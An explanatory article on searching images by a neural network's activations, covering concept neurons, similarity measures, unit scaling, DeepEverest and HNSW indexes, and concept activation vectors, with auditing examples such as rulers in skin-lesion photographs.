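# Finding images that share a concept by searching a neural network's activations

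## What does it mean to search images by a network's activations?

Activation-based image search ranks images by their activations, the numbers a neural network computes from each image, rather than by captions or file names. A network that classifies photographs computes long lists of these numbers for each photograph before it produces a label. Photographs with similar activations often share something a person can name, such as a street scene, a striped surface, or a ruler next to a skin mole. Some people run these searches to find pictures, while others use the pictures as evidence of what the network has learned or what was in its training data.

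### One photograph, layer by layer

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network that most people now call AlexNet. It is old and small, but it is a convenient network to follow a photograph through because its parts are easy to understand. The researchers trained it on 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Given a new photograph, it outputs a probability for every label.

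The photograph enters as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all, and passes through eight layers. A layer is a stage of the computation that takes in the numbers from the stage before and outputs new ones. A neuron, or unit, computes one of a layer's outputs. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, a number adjusted during training, and adds up the products. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation for that photograph.

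The first five layers are convolutional, so each neuron applies one small set of weights at every position across the image and produces a grid of values. AlexNet's first layer has 96 such neurons, each with a window 11 pixels wide that moves four pixels at a time, giving a grid of 55 by 55 values. After training, some of these neurons have high values at edges of a particular angle, others at blobs of colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues count every position in every grid as a separate neuron, which gives them a total of 650,000. Researchers who search by activation mostly count the whole grid as one neuron, or channel. In the last three layers, which have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons, each neuron has a single value, and a final formula turns the last 1,000 values into probabilities.

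An activation vector is the list of one layer's activations for one photograph. It has 4,096 entries for the last layer before AlexNet's labels. For a convolutional layer, people usually first shrink each grid of activations to one or two numbers, which is called pooling.

Krizhevsky and colleagues took five test photographs and found, for each one, the six training photographs whose 4,096-number vectors were closest to its own. The matches were generally not close pixel by pixel, and the dogs and elephants in them stood in a variety of poses. The vectors had evidently lost much of the detail about pose and kept something closer to the picture's subject. This is perhaps unsurprising for dogs and elephants, since the training labels name both.

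### Concepts that nobody labelled

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe and that someone could attach as a label to an image or part of one. It can be a property of the whole scene (rainy), an object (person), a part (leg), or a material, texture or colour (wooden, striped, green). Schwalbe is most interested in concepts that are missing from the network's own outputs, such as body parts in a network that only detects pedestrians.

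A network trained without any labels for legs may still learn to represent them, probably because doing so helps it get the labels it does have right. Early evidence comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), who trained a network of AlexNet's design in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled with one of 205 kinds of place. No label named an object. For each neuron, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped them to the region responsible, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. The share that did fit was the neuron's precision, which was above 75% for about 60% of the neurons in each layer. In the later layers, many of the themes were objects. Fifteen neurons had buildings as their theme,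 and six had lamps, each a different type.

Zhou and colleagues then asked why the network had neurons for those objects and not others. The number of neurons per object correlated more strongly with how often the object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54). In another experiment, they removed objects from each photograph one at a time for as long as the network still classified it correctly. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom photographs and the wall in 28%.

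The network has neurons for beds because beds help it recognize bedrooms. The same reasoning suggests that a concept that doesn't help with the task may barely show up in the activations. It also suggests that a network can learn a concept for a bad reason. If rulers appear mostly in photographs of malignant moles, a neuron for rulers would help a skin classifier as much as a neuron for beds helps this network.

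*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later and larger study, supports this account. It examined a classifier of 365 scene types, whose labels include airfield, hangar and runway, but not airplane. One of the 512 neurons in the classifier's last convolutional layer still activates much more strongly on airplanes than on other things. A single threshold on that neuron's peak value separated airplanes from other objects in a separate dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%). The neurons also contribute to scene classification. The four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers set those four to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%.

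Some neurons called "detectors" are not a reliable way to find a concept, though, even if they respond to it more strongly on average. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) lists fifteen neurons in another classifier, GoogLeNet, that earlier work had identified as bus detectors. All fifteen had a higher average activation on images of buses than on other images, but each was also active to some degree on more than 70% of the other images. Nine had a precision of 0.15 or less, and the highest precision was 0.58.

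### Two searches

There are two basic ways to query a network's activations. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021), which describes a database system built for this purpose, calls them "top-k highest" and "top-k most-similar" queries. In a top-k highest query, the user picks one or more neurons, and the search returns the k images that activate them most. In a top-k most-similar query, the user picks an image and a group of neurons, and the search returns the k images whose activations on those neurons are closest to the chosen image's.

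Zhou and colleagues found their 60 images per neuron with the first type of search. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early work, also used this type to display the training patterns that activate a channel and show how much those patterns can vary. AlexNet's dogs and elephants came from the second type of search.

Mathematically the two are close relatives. He and colleagues point out that a top-k highest query is a most-similar query whose target is an imaginary image with infinite activations. This is easy to check for one neuron. Let a(x) be its activation for image x, and let the target T be larger than any activation in the dataset. The distance from x to the target is T − a(x), which is smallest for the image with the largest a(x). With n neurons and ordinary Euclidean distance, the squared distance is

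nT² − 2T·(a₁(x) + … + aₙ(x)) + (a₁(x)² + … + aₙ(x)²).

The first term is the same for every image, and as T grows the second term becomes much larger than the third, so the images end up ranked by their summed activations.

In practice people use the two kinds of search together. He and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know why a network labels a photograph as a dog. The user finds the neurons that are most active for the photograph, guesses that they respond to floppy ears, and then searches for the images most similar to it on those neurons alone. Results showing floppy-eared animals of all sorts support the guess, but brown dogs on lawns probably don't. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) shows both kinds of result for a network trained on a counting task: the eight most activating images for each of four neurons, and the nearest training images for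 a set of queries. Both searches returned images with similar content and scene layout.

These queries require a lot of storage or computing time. Storing every activation of ResNet50, a common classifier, for 10,000 images takes 1.35 terabytes, according to He and colleagues. When they stored nothing and computed activations on demand, one query on a late layer took 121.6 seconds, including 121.4 seconds to run the network. Anyone without a special index therefore has good reason to choose one layer in advance and store only its activations.

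### Whose activations?

A keyword search finds only what somebody wrote down. If a clinic files a photograph under "melanoma, left forearm", a search for "ruler" will miss it even if the photograph shows one. Content-based image retrieval, a research field since the early 1990s, tries to avoid this problem by comparing the pictures themselves. In *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (2000), Smeulders, Worring and colleagues reviewed 200 references and sorted the methods by colour, texture and local geometry, all of which programmers had to define by hand. Such features are fairly similar for a lawn and a billiard table. Researchers call this problem the semantic gap. According to *Image Search Engines*, low-level features are often too restricted to describe an image's meaning. *A Decade Survey of Content Based Image Retrieval using Deep Learning* (2020) recounts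 how features learned by networks then replaced the hand-made ones.

Activation search uses much the same methods as modern image retrieval, but the two have different criteria for success. In *Neural Codes for Image Retrieval*, Babenko, Slesarev and colleagues (2014) used the activations of an AlexNet-style classifier to find photographs of the same object. On a benchmark with four photographs per object, an average of 3.43 of the first four results were correct. Retraining the network on photographs of household objects on a turntable raised the average to 3.56, while retraining on landmarks instead lowered it to 3.29. Changing the network to improve the search makes sense for someone who wants pictures, but an auditor who did so would no longer be examining the original network.

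The same difference determines which network to search with. It can be the network under audit or a separate encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. An encoder's output vector for an image is called an embedding, and a common way to look for shared content is to find images whose embeddings are close together. *Concept Retrieval* (2025), for instance, aims to find images that share a concept with a given image. It requires the results for one concept to be accurate, varied and different from the results for the next. These requirements apply only to the retrieved images, so any encoder whose results meet them is suitable.

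A hospital might worry that its skin classifier responds to rulers in photographs. A search with CLIP may well find the photographs with rulers, which is useful to know about the dataset, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier's activations change when a ruler is present. Searching with the classifier's own activations tests this, although a difference in activations would not prove that rulers change the diagnosis. CLIP is still useful in such an audit because it can collect the ruler photographs to run through the classifier.

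A bad result also means different things in the two cases. If CLIP returns the wrong pictures, the user needs a better encoder, but wrong pictures from the audited network are evidence about what its features represent. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) treats retrieval quality as a measure of how well a network's features separate similar concepts. In one example where they do not, a query showing people playing baseball returned people doing other sports, such as skiing, regardless of the stadium. This is a hint that those features encode a person in action and not much about the game.

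### Scoring a search

In an invented example, a dataset has 10,000 skin photographs, 100 of which contain a ruler. A search for rulers ranks all 10,000, and 60 of the top 100 contain one.

Precision at k is the share of the first k images that contain the concept, so precision at 100 is 60/100, or 0.6. Recall at k is the share of all the images containing the concept that appear among the first k. Recall at 100 is also 0.6, because the dataset happens to contain 100 rulers, the same number as the cut-off. A random order would score about 0.01 on both. If the other 40 rulers are scattered at random through the rest of the ranking, the first 1,000 images contain about 64 rulers, which gives a precision of 0.064 and a recall of 0.64.

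AUROC scores the whole ranking without a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with a ruler ranks above a randomly chosen photograph without one, so a random order gets 0.5 and a perfect order gets 1. The ranking above gets about 0.80.

A search can have a high AUROC even if its top results contain no relevant images. A second search might rank 400 photographs without rulers first, followed by all 100 with rulers. Each ruler photograph would still outrank 9,500 of the 9,900 photographs without rulers, so the AUROC would be 0.96, well above the first search's. But precision at 100 would be zero, and someone looking only at the top results would conclude that the search had nothing to do with rulers.

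Rarity causes a similar problem for the airplane neuron's balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on images with and without the concept, so it doesn't account for how rare the concept is. If a ruler neuron were right 85.6% of the time on both groups, it would flag about 86 of the 100 ruler photographs and about 1,426 of the others. Fewer than 6% of the flagged photographs would contain a ruler.

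Recall and AUROC also require knowing whether each of the 10,000 photographs contains a ruler. Precision at k requires judging only k images, so it is the practical choice when nobody has labelled the concept. Zhou and colleagues in effect scored each neuron by precision at 60. Their scoring was generous, because the workers named the concept after seeing the same 60 images that they then marked against it.

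## How does a search from an example image work?

Someone has a photograph of a mole with a ruler beside it and wants to find others like it. They choose a trained network and one of its layers, run this query photograph and every photograph in the dataset through the network, and record that layer's activations. They pool each photograph's activations into one vector, put the units on a common scale, and compute how close each vector is to the query's. They then rank the photographs by closeness and take the first k as the results.

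A programmer could write this search in an afternoon. The hard part is choosing how to do most of the steps, because two sensible choices can return different photographs.

### Choosing a network and a layer

The right network depends on whether the goal is an audit or just finding pictures. The right layer is less obvious, and the choice largely determines what kind of similarity the search finds.

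Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, grouped images with similar activations, one layer at a time. In the first layer of a small network for handwritten digits, the method put left-leaning, right-leaning and upright 1s in separate groups. They also followed a photograph of a moving van through ResNet50. It was grouped first with objects in nature, then with vehicles, and at the output with other moving vans.

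Early layers generally gave fewer groups, which were also harder to interpret. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest this is because early layers respond to things like colours and line segments. Photographs of dogs may all contain fur and a snout, but their colours and lines differ with the breed, the pose and the background.

A search on an early layer mostly matches colours, edges and textures, and a search on a late layer mostly matches objects. The output layer is usually too late. Each of its units stands for a label, so the nearest neighbours there are images that the network classifies similarly. A ruler is an object, but a skin classifier has no label for it, so one of the last layers before the output seems a good place to start searching for rulers. By then, though, the network may have discarded information that didn't help with the diagnosis. It is hard to know in advance at which layer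 this happens, so it makes sense to try several.

### Pooling over positions

A convolutional layer gives a grid of values for each unit. Comparing these grids position by position can miss a concept that two images share if it appears in a different place in each. Suppose a unit responds to rulers and its grid has four positions. A ruler at the left edge of one photograph gives (8, 0, 0, 0), and a ruler at the right edge of another gives (0, 0, 0, 8). Pooling reduces each grid to one number, which is the same for both photographs.

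Bäuerle and colleagues compare four ways to pool: taking the maximum, both the minimum and maximum, the mean, or both the mean and the standard deviation (how much the values vary across the grid). This table shows the results for three invented grids from a unit that responds to stripes.

| Photograph | Grid | Maximum | Minimum and maximum | Mean | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
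| Small striped tie | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 and 8 | 2 | 2 and 3.5 |
| Zebra filling half the frame | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 and 8 | 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Faint stripes everywhere | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 and 0 |

The maximum records the strength of the best match but not how much of the image matched, so the tie and the zebra look the same. Adding the minimum doesn't separate them. The minimum is mainly useful in layers whose units can go negative, where a strongly negative value may indicate an opposite feature, such as a curved line for a unit that responds to straight ones. After a layer that sets negative values to zero, the minimum is often zero.

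The mean reflects the total amount of the feature, so a strong feature in a small area can have the same mean as a weak one across a large area. The tie and the faint stripes both have a mean of 2. Adding the standard deviation gives all three photographs different values but doubles the length of the vector.

Bäuerle and colleagues grouped images by their pooled activations in an early layer of Inception V3, another image classifier. Pooling by the maximum, with or without the minimum, put photographs with artificial white backgrounds in the same group as photographs that only had bright areas. The mean separated the two kinds but split the white backgrounds across three groups. The mean with the standard deviation put most of the white backgrounds in one group. They judged the groups by eye and did not search from an example image, so this is only modest evidence about which pooling works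 best for search.

For a small object, the maximum may well be a better choice than the mean. If a ruler covers one position in a 7 by 7 grid, an activation of 8 there adds only 0.16 to the mean, so a photograph with a faint response of 0.2 everywhere would score higher. The maximum would still be 8. Bäuerle and colleagues consider this sensitivity to small, strong responses a weakness of the maximum, but it would help someone looking for rulers at the edge of photographs.

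All four methods lose both where each unit was active and which units were active in the same place. If one unit responds to red and another to balls, a red ball beside a blue cube can get the same two numbers as a blue ball beside a red cube. The search can tell these photographs apart only if some other unit responds to the combination.

### Three ways to compare two vectors

Each image now has one vector with n entries. Let q be the query's vector and x another image's. The three usual measures are

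Euclidean distance: d(q, x) = √((q₁ − x₁)² + … + (qₙ − xₙ)²)

dot product: q · x = q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ

cosine similarity: cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

where ‖q‖ is the length of the vector, √(q₁² + … + qₙ²). A good match has a small distance, a large dot product or a large cosine similarity. If no activation is negative, cosine similarity lies between 0 and 1.

These measures can give completely different results, even with two units and three candidates. Suppose one unit responds to fur and the other to stripes, and the query's vector is (2, 1).

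| Image | Fur | Stripes | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | **1.000** | 1.12 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.949 | **1.00** | 6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0.894 | 3.16 | **10** |

A ranks first by cosine similarity because it has fur and stripes in the same proportions as the query, though at half the strength. B's amounts of fur and stripes are closest to the query's. C ranks first by dot product because it has so much fur, even though it has no stripes and the query has some.

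It isn't obvious which of these measures is right. Cosine similarity suits a search where faint stripes should count as much as bold ones, but it treats an image with almost no activation as a full match if its tiny values have the same proportions as the query's. The dot product tends to favour images with high activations whatever the query is. Euclidean distance, which Krizhevsky and colleagues used to find similar images of dogs and elephants with AlexNet, penalises any difference in activation strength.

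The disagreement comes from the lengths of the vectors. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

d(q, x)² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2(q · x).

If all the candidate vectors have the same length, the one closest to the query also has the largest dot product with it. When the query q and every candidate x have length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity, and the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(q, x). *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) uses this identity to show that cosine and Euclidean searches return the same neighbours on such vectors.

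### The scale of a unit is arbitrary

Unlike the numbers for fur and stripes in the example, the activations of real units don't share a common scale. If one unit ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, the second dominates all three measures. Bäuerle and colleagues point out that a wider range doesn't necessarily make a unit more important, because the weights in later layers can compensate for differences in scale.

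The argument is exact for a ReLU network. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the name of the rule by which AlexNet's neurons replace negative totals with zero. For any positive number c,

ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z).

If we multiply all of a unit's incoming weights by c, together with its bias (a constant that many networks add to the total), its activation changes from a to ca. If we then divide its outgoing weights by c, a unit in the next layer that used to receive wa from it receives (w/c)(ca), which is still wa. Later layers are therefore unaffected, and the network gives the same output for every image. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) calls this a well-known fact and notes that it also holds for leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative totals instead of setting them to zero.

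But multiplying the stripes unit by 10 can change the search results, for example with a query at (1, 1), an image X at (1, 0.4) and an image Y at (0.3, 1).

| Measure | X before | Y before | X after | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | **0.919** | 0.880 | 0.989 | **0.998** |
| Euclidean distance | **0.6** | 0.7 | 6.0 | **0.7** |
| Dot product | **1.4** | 1.3 | 41 | **100.3** |

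By all three measures, X is the better match before the change and Y after it. So two skin classifiers that agree on every diagnosis could return different photographs for the same query.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which invertible linear changes to a layer's totals have an equivalent change after the ReLU. The only such changes are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. Reordering doesn't affect a search, as long as the order is the same for all images, but rescaling does. Networks with residual connections, such as ResNet50, have somewhat less freedom to make these changes, because the connections carry activations past a few layers, and the layers they join have to be rescaled together.

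Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small trained network. They randomly reordered and rescaled the units of one layer, froze that layer and all earlier ones, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. They then compared this with a random rotation, which replaces each unit's total with a mixture of all the units' totals. The network lost much less accuracy from reordering and rescaling than from rotation. They speculate that this may justify looking at individual units in ReLU networks. If so, "this unit responds to stripes" can be a fact about the network, even though the size of the unit's activations is arbitrary.

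Training gives each unit a scale, but there is no particular reason for that scale to be the right one for comparing images. It depends partly on the training method. For example, a penalty on large weights favors some scales over others.

### Dividing by the maximum

Bäuerle and colleagues deal with this by dividing each unit by its maximum absolute activation over the dataset:

â(x) = a(x) / max |a(x′)|, with the maximum taken over all images x′.

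If someone multiplies the unit by c, both the top and the bottom of this fraction are multiplied by c, so c cancels. In the example, suppose that the dataset contains only the query, X and Y. Both units then have a maximum of 1, so the division changes nothing and X comes first. After the multiplication by 10, the stripes unit has a maximum of 10, and dividing by 10 restores the original vectors, so X still comes first. Bäuerle and colleagues don't subtract anything from the activations, because they want zero to keep meaning that the feature is absent.

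Dividing each unit's activations by their maximum over the dataset removes the ambiguity from rescaling, but the new scale depends on a single image per unit. Suppose someone adds a photograph of a very furry animal to the dataset, with an activation of 10 on the fur unit. Dividing by the new maximum turns the query into (0.1, 1), X into (0.1, 0.4) and Y into (0.03, 1). These vectors have the same proportions as the ones after the rescaling, so the cosine similarities are again 0.989 for X and 0.998 for Y. Y comes first, even though the network, the query and both candidates are unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation would also cancel c and would depend less on one image, but it could give a different ranking.

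The division gives every unit the same range, even though some units matter more than others. A unit that barely affects the output then counts as much as one that largely determines it, and a unit whose activations are always tiny, and perhaps mostly noise, gets the same range as the others. Weighting each unit by the size of its outgoing weights would also cancel c and might seem fairer, but each unit has many outgoing weights, and Bäuerle and colleagues see no clear way to combine them into one number.

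Units with overlapping meanings are another problem. Zhou and colleagues' scene classifier had fifteen units whose theme was buildings. A search over all its units would in effect count buildings many times, even if each unit were carefully scaled.

Whitening addresses this by rescaling combinations of units rather than single ones. It multiplies every activation vector by a matrix that makes the units uncorrelated and equally variable across the dataset. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, recommends whitening for a broader version of the scaling problem. This version arises because a classifier's last step is linear until it computes probabilities, so someone could insert any invertible matrix just before that step and cancel that matrix in the final weights.

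Cain did this to a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and compared each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity before and after. The predictions stayed the same. On average, 72% of the distinct images across the two lists appeared in both, which means the lists shared roughly 8.4 of their ten neighbours. (Cain takes an almost identical figure from another experiment to mean that 28% of the neighbours changed, but it is closer to 16%.) With a stronger matrix, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of images.

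These results show how much the neighbours could change without affecting the predictions, but two separately trained networks might not differ by that much. A ReLU layer couldn't produce most of these matrices by itself, so Cain had to insert them.

Whitening has a drawback too. In Cain's experiment on handwritten digits, the variance along the directions of activation space ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. Whitening makes these variances equal, which stretches the direction with the least variance about 49 times as much as the one with the most. This helps if the low-variance directions contain useful detail, but if they contain noise, the search will rank images by noise.

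### Is cosine similarity meaningful at all?

A well-known warning about cosine similarity comes from research on recommender systems. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies a linear model that learns one vector per user and one per item, such as a film. The model predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of the two vectors. After training, people often compare films with each other by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

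Like a ReLU network, this model can be rescaled without changing its output. Multiplying the first entry of every user's vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every film's vector by 10 leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosine similarity between films. Under one common training objective, which penalises only the size of the predictions, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. Steck and colleagues show that in a model with as many dimensions as films, one rescaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different films exactly zero.

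Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and plotted the similarities between items. The plots differed greatly between rescalings, even though all the rescalings were fairly reasonable. Another common objective penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. This leaves only one solution, apart from rotations, which don't affect cosine similarity. They say it is still unknown whether that solution gives the best similarities.

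Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers may have different penalties and each penalty implies a scale. The ReLU argument supports part of this expectation, since it proves that hidden layers in image classifiers have the same freedom. It doesn't show how much that freedom worsens the rankings in practice.

Switching to the dot product doesn't solve the problem for image search. The recommender's predictions stay the same because the changes to the user vectors and the film vectors cancel out. The vectors for two films, or two photographs, change in the same way, so their dot product changes.

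Steck and colleagues suggest training the model on cosine similarity, or comparing its outputs instead of its embeddings. Bouhsine replies that cosine similarity is fine for networks that scale every vector to length 1 during training, as CLIP does. Stretching one entry of all its embeddings would change most of their lengths, so the entries can't be rescaled freely. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't have this effect, because the arbitrary scales have already influenced their directions.

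I find this reply convincing for CLIP's embeddings, but it doesn't help with the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier, which is where an auditor has to search. It also shows only that the similarities are well defined, not that they match what a person would call similar.

A fixed similarity cut-off, such as "everything above 0.8", isn't safe to reuse with another network. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a cosine similarity of 0.8 between two sentences corresponds to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one text encoder and 0.189 with another. The pairs keep their order, so a ranking is still usable.

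### What a search costs

Without stored activations, a query on ResNet50 takes two minutes, nearly all of it spent running the network, so comparing vectors faster doesn't help. When He and colleagues tried two standard search structures, the k-d tree and the ball tree, the query took a fraction of a second longer.

Storing every activation avoids the wait but takes more than a terabyte. Building a search structure in advance is also difficult, because He and colleagues' system, DeepEverest, lets users choose the units when they search. A layer of 4,096 units has more than 11 billion possible groups of three, and each would need its own structure.

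DeepEverest instead stores a rough version of every activation. For each unit, it sorts the images by activation and cuts the list into partitions of equal size. It stores only each image's partition number and the lowest and highest activation in each partition. An invented example with six photographs, two units and two partitions per unit shows how this saves work. The user wants the one photograph most similar to the query, Q, and the distance is the sum of the differences on the two units.

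| Photograph | Unit 1 | Partition | Unit 2 | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 9 | top | 8 | top |
| A | 8 | top | 7 | top |
| B | 5 | top | 2 | bottom |
| C | 3 | bottom | 4 | top |
| D | 2 | bottom | 1 | bottom |
| E | 0 | bottom | 0 | bottom |

The index contains the partitions and their ranges, but not the individual activations. DeepEverest runs the network on Q and gets activations of (9, 8), both in the top partitions of their units. It then runs the network on A, B and C, the other photographs in those partitions. Their distances from Q are 2, 10 and 10.

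The lowest activation in the top partition for unit 1 is 5, so the two remaining photographs, D and E, can't be above 5 on that unit, which puts them at least 4 away from Q. The lowest activation in the top partition for unit 2 is 4, which adds at least another 4. D and E are therefore at least 8 away, and A is only 2 away, so DeepEverest stops and returns A. The answer is exact even though DeepEverest never runs the network on D or E. If the user had asked for two photographs, DeepEverest would have had to open the bottom partitions as well, because the second-closest photograph found so far is 10 away, which is more than 8.

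With 64 partitions, a partition number takes 6 bits, about 19% of the 32 bits usually used to store an activation. DeepEverest also keeps the exact values of each unit's highest activations, which speeds up searches on the units that are most active for the query. When storage was limited to 20% of what all the activations would need, He and colleagues measured queries up to 63.5 times as fast as running the network on every image. The smallest speedup on ResNet50 was a factor of 1.35.

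How much computation DeepEverest saves depends heavily on the number of units in the query. In a test on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 64 partitions, the VGG16 classifier had to process 159 images for a query on one unit in a late layer, 618 for three units and 2,227 for ten. With more units, the distances between images become more similar, so the lower bound rules out fewer images. DeepEverest therefore suits someone investigating a few units at a time and often changing which ones. It would probably save very little in a search over a whole layer.

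The index also takes time to build, since the network has to process every image once. DeepEverest can delay this work by building a layer's index only when someone first queries that layer, which makes the first query slow but later ones fast.

### When an ordinary index is enough

Most searches from an example image can use a single fixed vector for each image, computed with one layer, one kind of pooling and one scale for each unit. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 16 kilobytes, so 10,000 images take about 164 megabytes. After the network has run once over the dataset, the computer can compare each query with all the stored vectors in well under a second.

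Comparing the query with every vector takes time in proportion to the size of the dataset, which becomes a problem with many millions of images. An approximate nearest-neighbour index avoids most of the comparisons but can miss a few of the nearest vectors. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) describes a popular index called hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW), which is a stack of graphs. The bottom graph links every vector to some of its near neighbours. Each graph above it contains a smaller random selection of the vectors, with longer links between them.

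A search starts at the top level and moves from the current vector to the linked vector closest to the query, repeating this until no link leads any closer. It then continues from the same vector one level down. On the bottom level, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and returns the k closest to the query. The long links cover most of the distance in a few steps, and the search time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of vectors. A longer candidate list makes the search slower but more accurate.

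Malkov and Yashunin measure accuracy by recall, which here means the share of the true k nearest vectors that the index finds. This differs from the share of all ruler photographs that a search finds, because an index with perfect recall still returns the wrong photographs if the network's vectors don't separate rulers from other things.

The user has to choose the distance measure before building an HNSW index, because the index's links depend on which vectors are close. For cosine similarity, the user can scale all the vectors to length 1 and use Euclidean distance, which gives the same ranking. Changing the layer or the scale of the units means building a new index, so it is better to experiment first with exact comparisons on a few thousand images. Exact comparisons are also safer when an auditor wants to draw a conclusion from a photograph's absence from the results, since an approximate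 index may have missed it.

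## How do you search for one concept when you have labelled examples of it?

A search from one photograph of a mole and a ruler may return images with similar rulers, moles or skin, because the query's activations reflect all of these. Someone who has a few dozen photographs with rulers and a few dozen without can search for rulers specifically. They can find how the activations differ between the two groups, then rank the images in the dataset by how strongly their activations show that difference.

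### Ranking by a single neuron

The simplest way is to find one neuron that is more active on the photographs with rulers, then rank all the other photographs by its activation. This is a top-k highest query in which the labelled examples help choose the neuron. It works well if the network has a neuron that is active for rulers and not much else.

Many concepts have no such neuron. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. One is redundancy, where several neurons represent the same concept. Zhou and colleagues' scene classifier had six lamp neurons, each for a different type of lamp, so a search with any one of them would probably miss many lamps. The other is polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Tinkering Under the Hood* (Krishnan and Ramanan, 2016) shows an AlexNet neuron whose strongest matches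 look roughly like keyboards, cruise ships and text, so it would be a poor way to find ships.

Krishnan and Ramanan plot a neuron's strongest matches on a two-dimensional map, based on the activations that feed into the neuron. The user then draws a line by hand to separate the wanted matches from the rest. If the map is a linear projection, the line converts directly into a new set of weights, which in effect defines a new neuron.

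### How many neurons does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) point out in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts to represent, so some concepts must correspond to combinations of neurons. They tested this on AlexNet with more than 60,000 images and 1,189 labelled concepts, including scenes, objects, textures and colours. For each concept, they trained one classifier on the average activations of all the neurons in a layer, and another on only the neuron with the largest weight.

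In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the single neuron for 88.1% of concepts. On a harder task, marking which pixels belong to the concept, it did so for 75.7%. For colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single neurons.

A single neuron gave a more accurate classifier than a combination for 133 concepts in that layer, and 103 of these had at most 20 training images. With so few images, a combination can easily fit their accidental features because it has many more weights to fit. This suggests that someone with only ten photographs of rulers should at least try the best single neuron.

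Finding most concepts didn't require the whole layer. Accuracy levelled off at about 15 neurons for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts share neurons. One neuron in the last convolutional layer seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals, and it helps to recognise sheep, horses and cows. About 15% of the neurons in the first layer were each the best single neuron for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task. Some of this sharing was inevitable because there were more than ten concepts for every neuron in that layer. The best neuron for a concept may also still be a poor match for it.

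Fong and Vedaldi also found that the best single neuron for dogs or trains marked no part of the object in many images, often because its activation never reached the threshold. A search with that neuron might have good precision at the top of the ranking but would have poor recall.

### Building a concept activation vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way for users to find such a combination for any concept they have examples of. They call the result a concept activation vector, or CAV. To search with one, the user does the following:

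1. Collect some images that contain the concept and some that don't. Kim and colleagues got results with about 30 images from a search engine, and used random photographs as the counterexamples.
2. Run the network on all of them and record each image's activation vector a(x) at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier on these vectors. It has one weight per neuron, which together form a vector h, and a constant b. Training adjusts them to make h · a(x) + b positive for images with the concept and negative for images without it.
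4. Keep h, which is the CAV, and discard b.
5. Compute the concept score s(x) = h · a(x) for every other image and rank the images by it.

Discarding b doesn't change the ranking, because b would add the same amount to every score. Ranking by a single neuron is the special case where h is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others.

The usual classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). If t is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others, an SVM minimises the average over the training images of

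max(0, 1 − t(h · a(x) + b))

plus a penalty on the length of h. The first part is zero for any image that is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, so the images near the boundary largely determine h.

Kim and colleagues rank by the cosine similarity between h and a(x), so an image can't rank highly just because its activations are large overall. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues use the score as it is.

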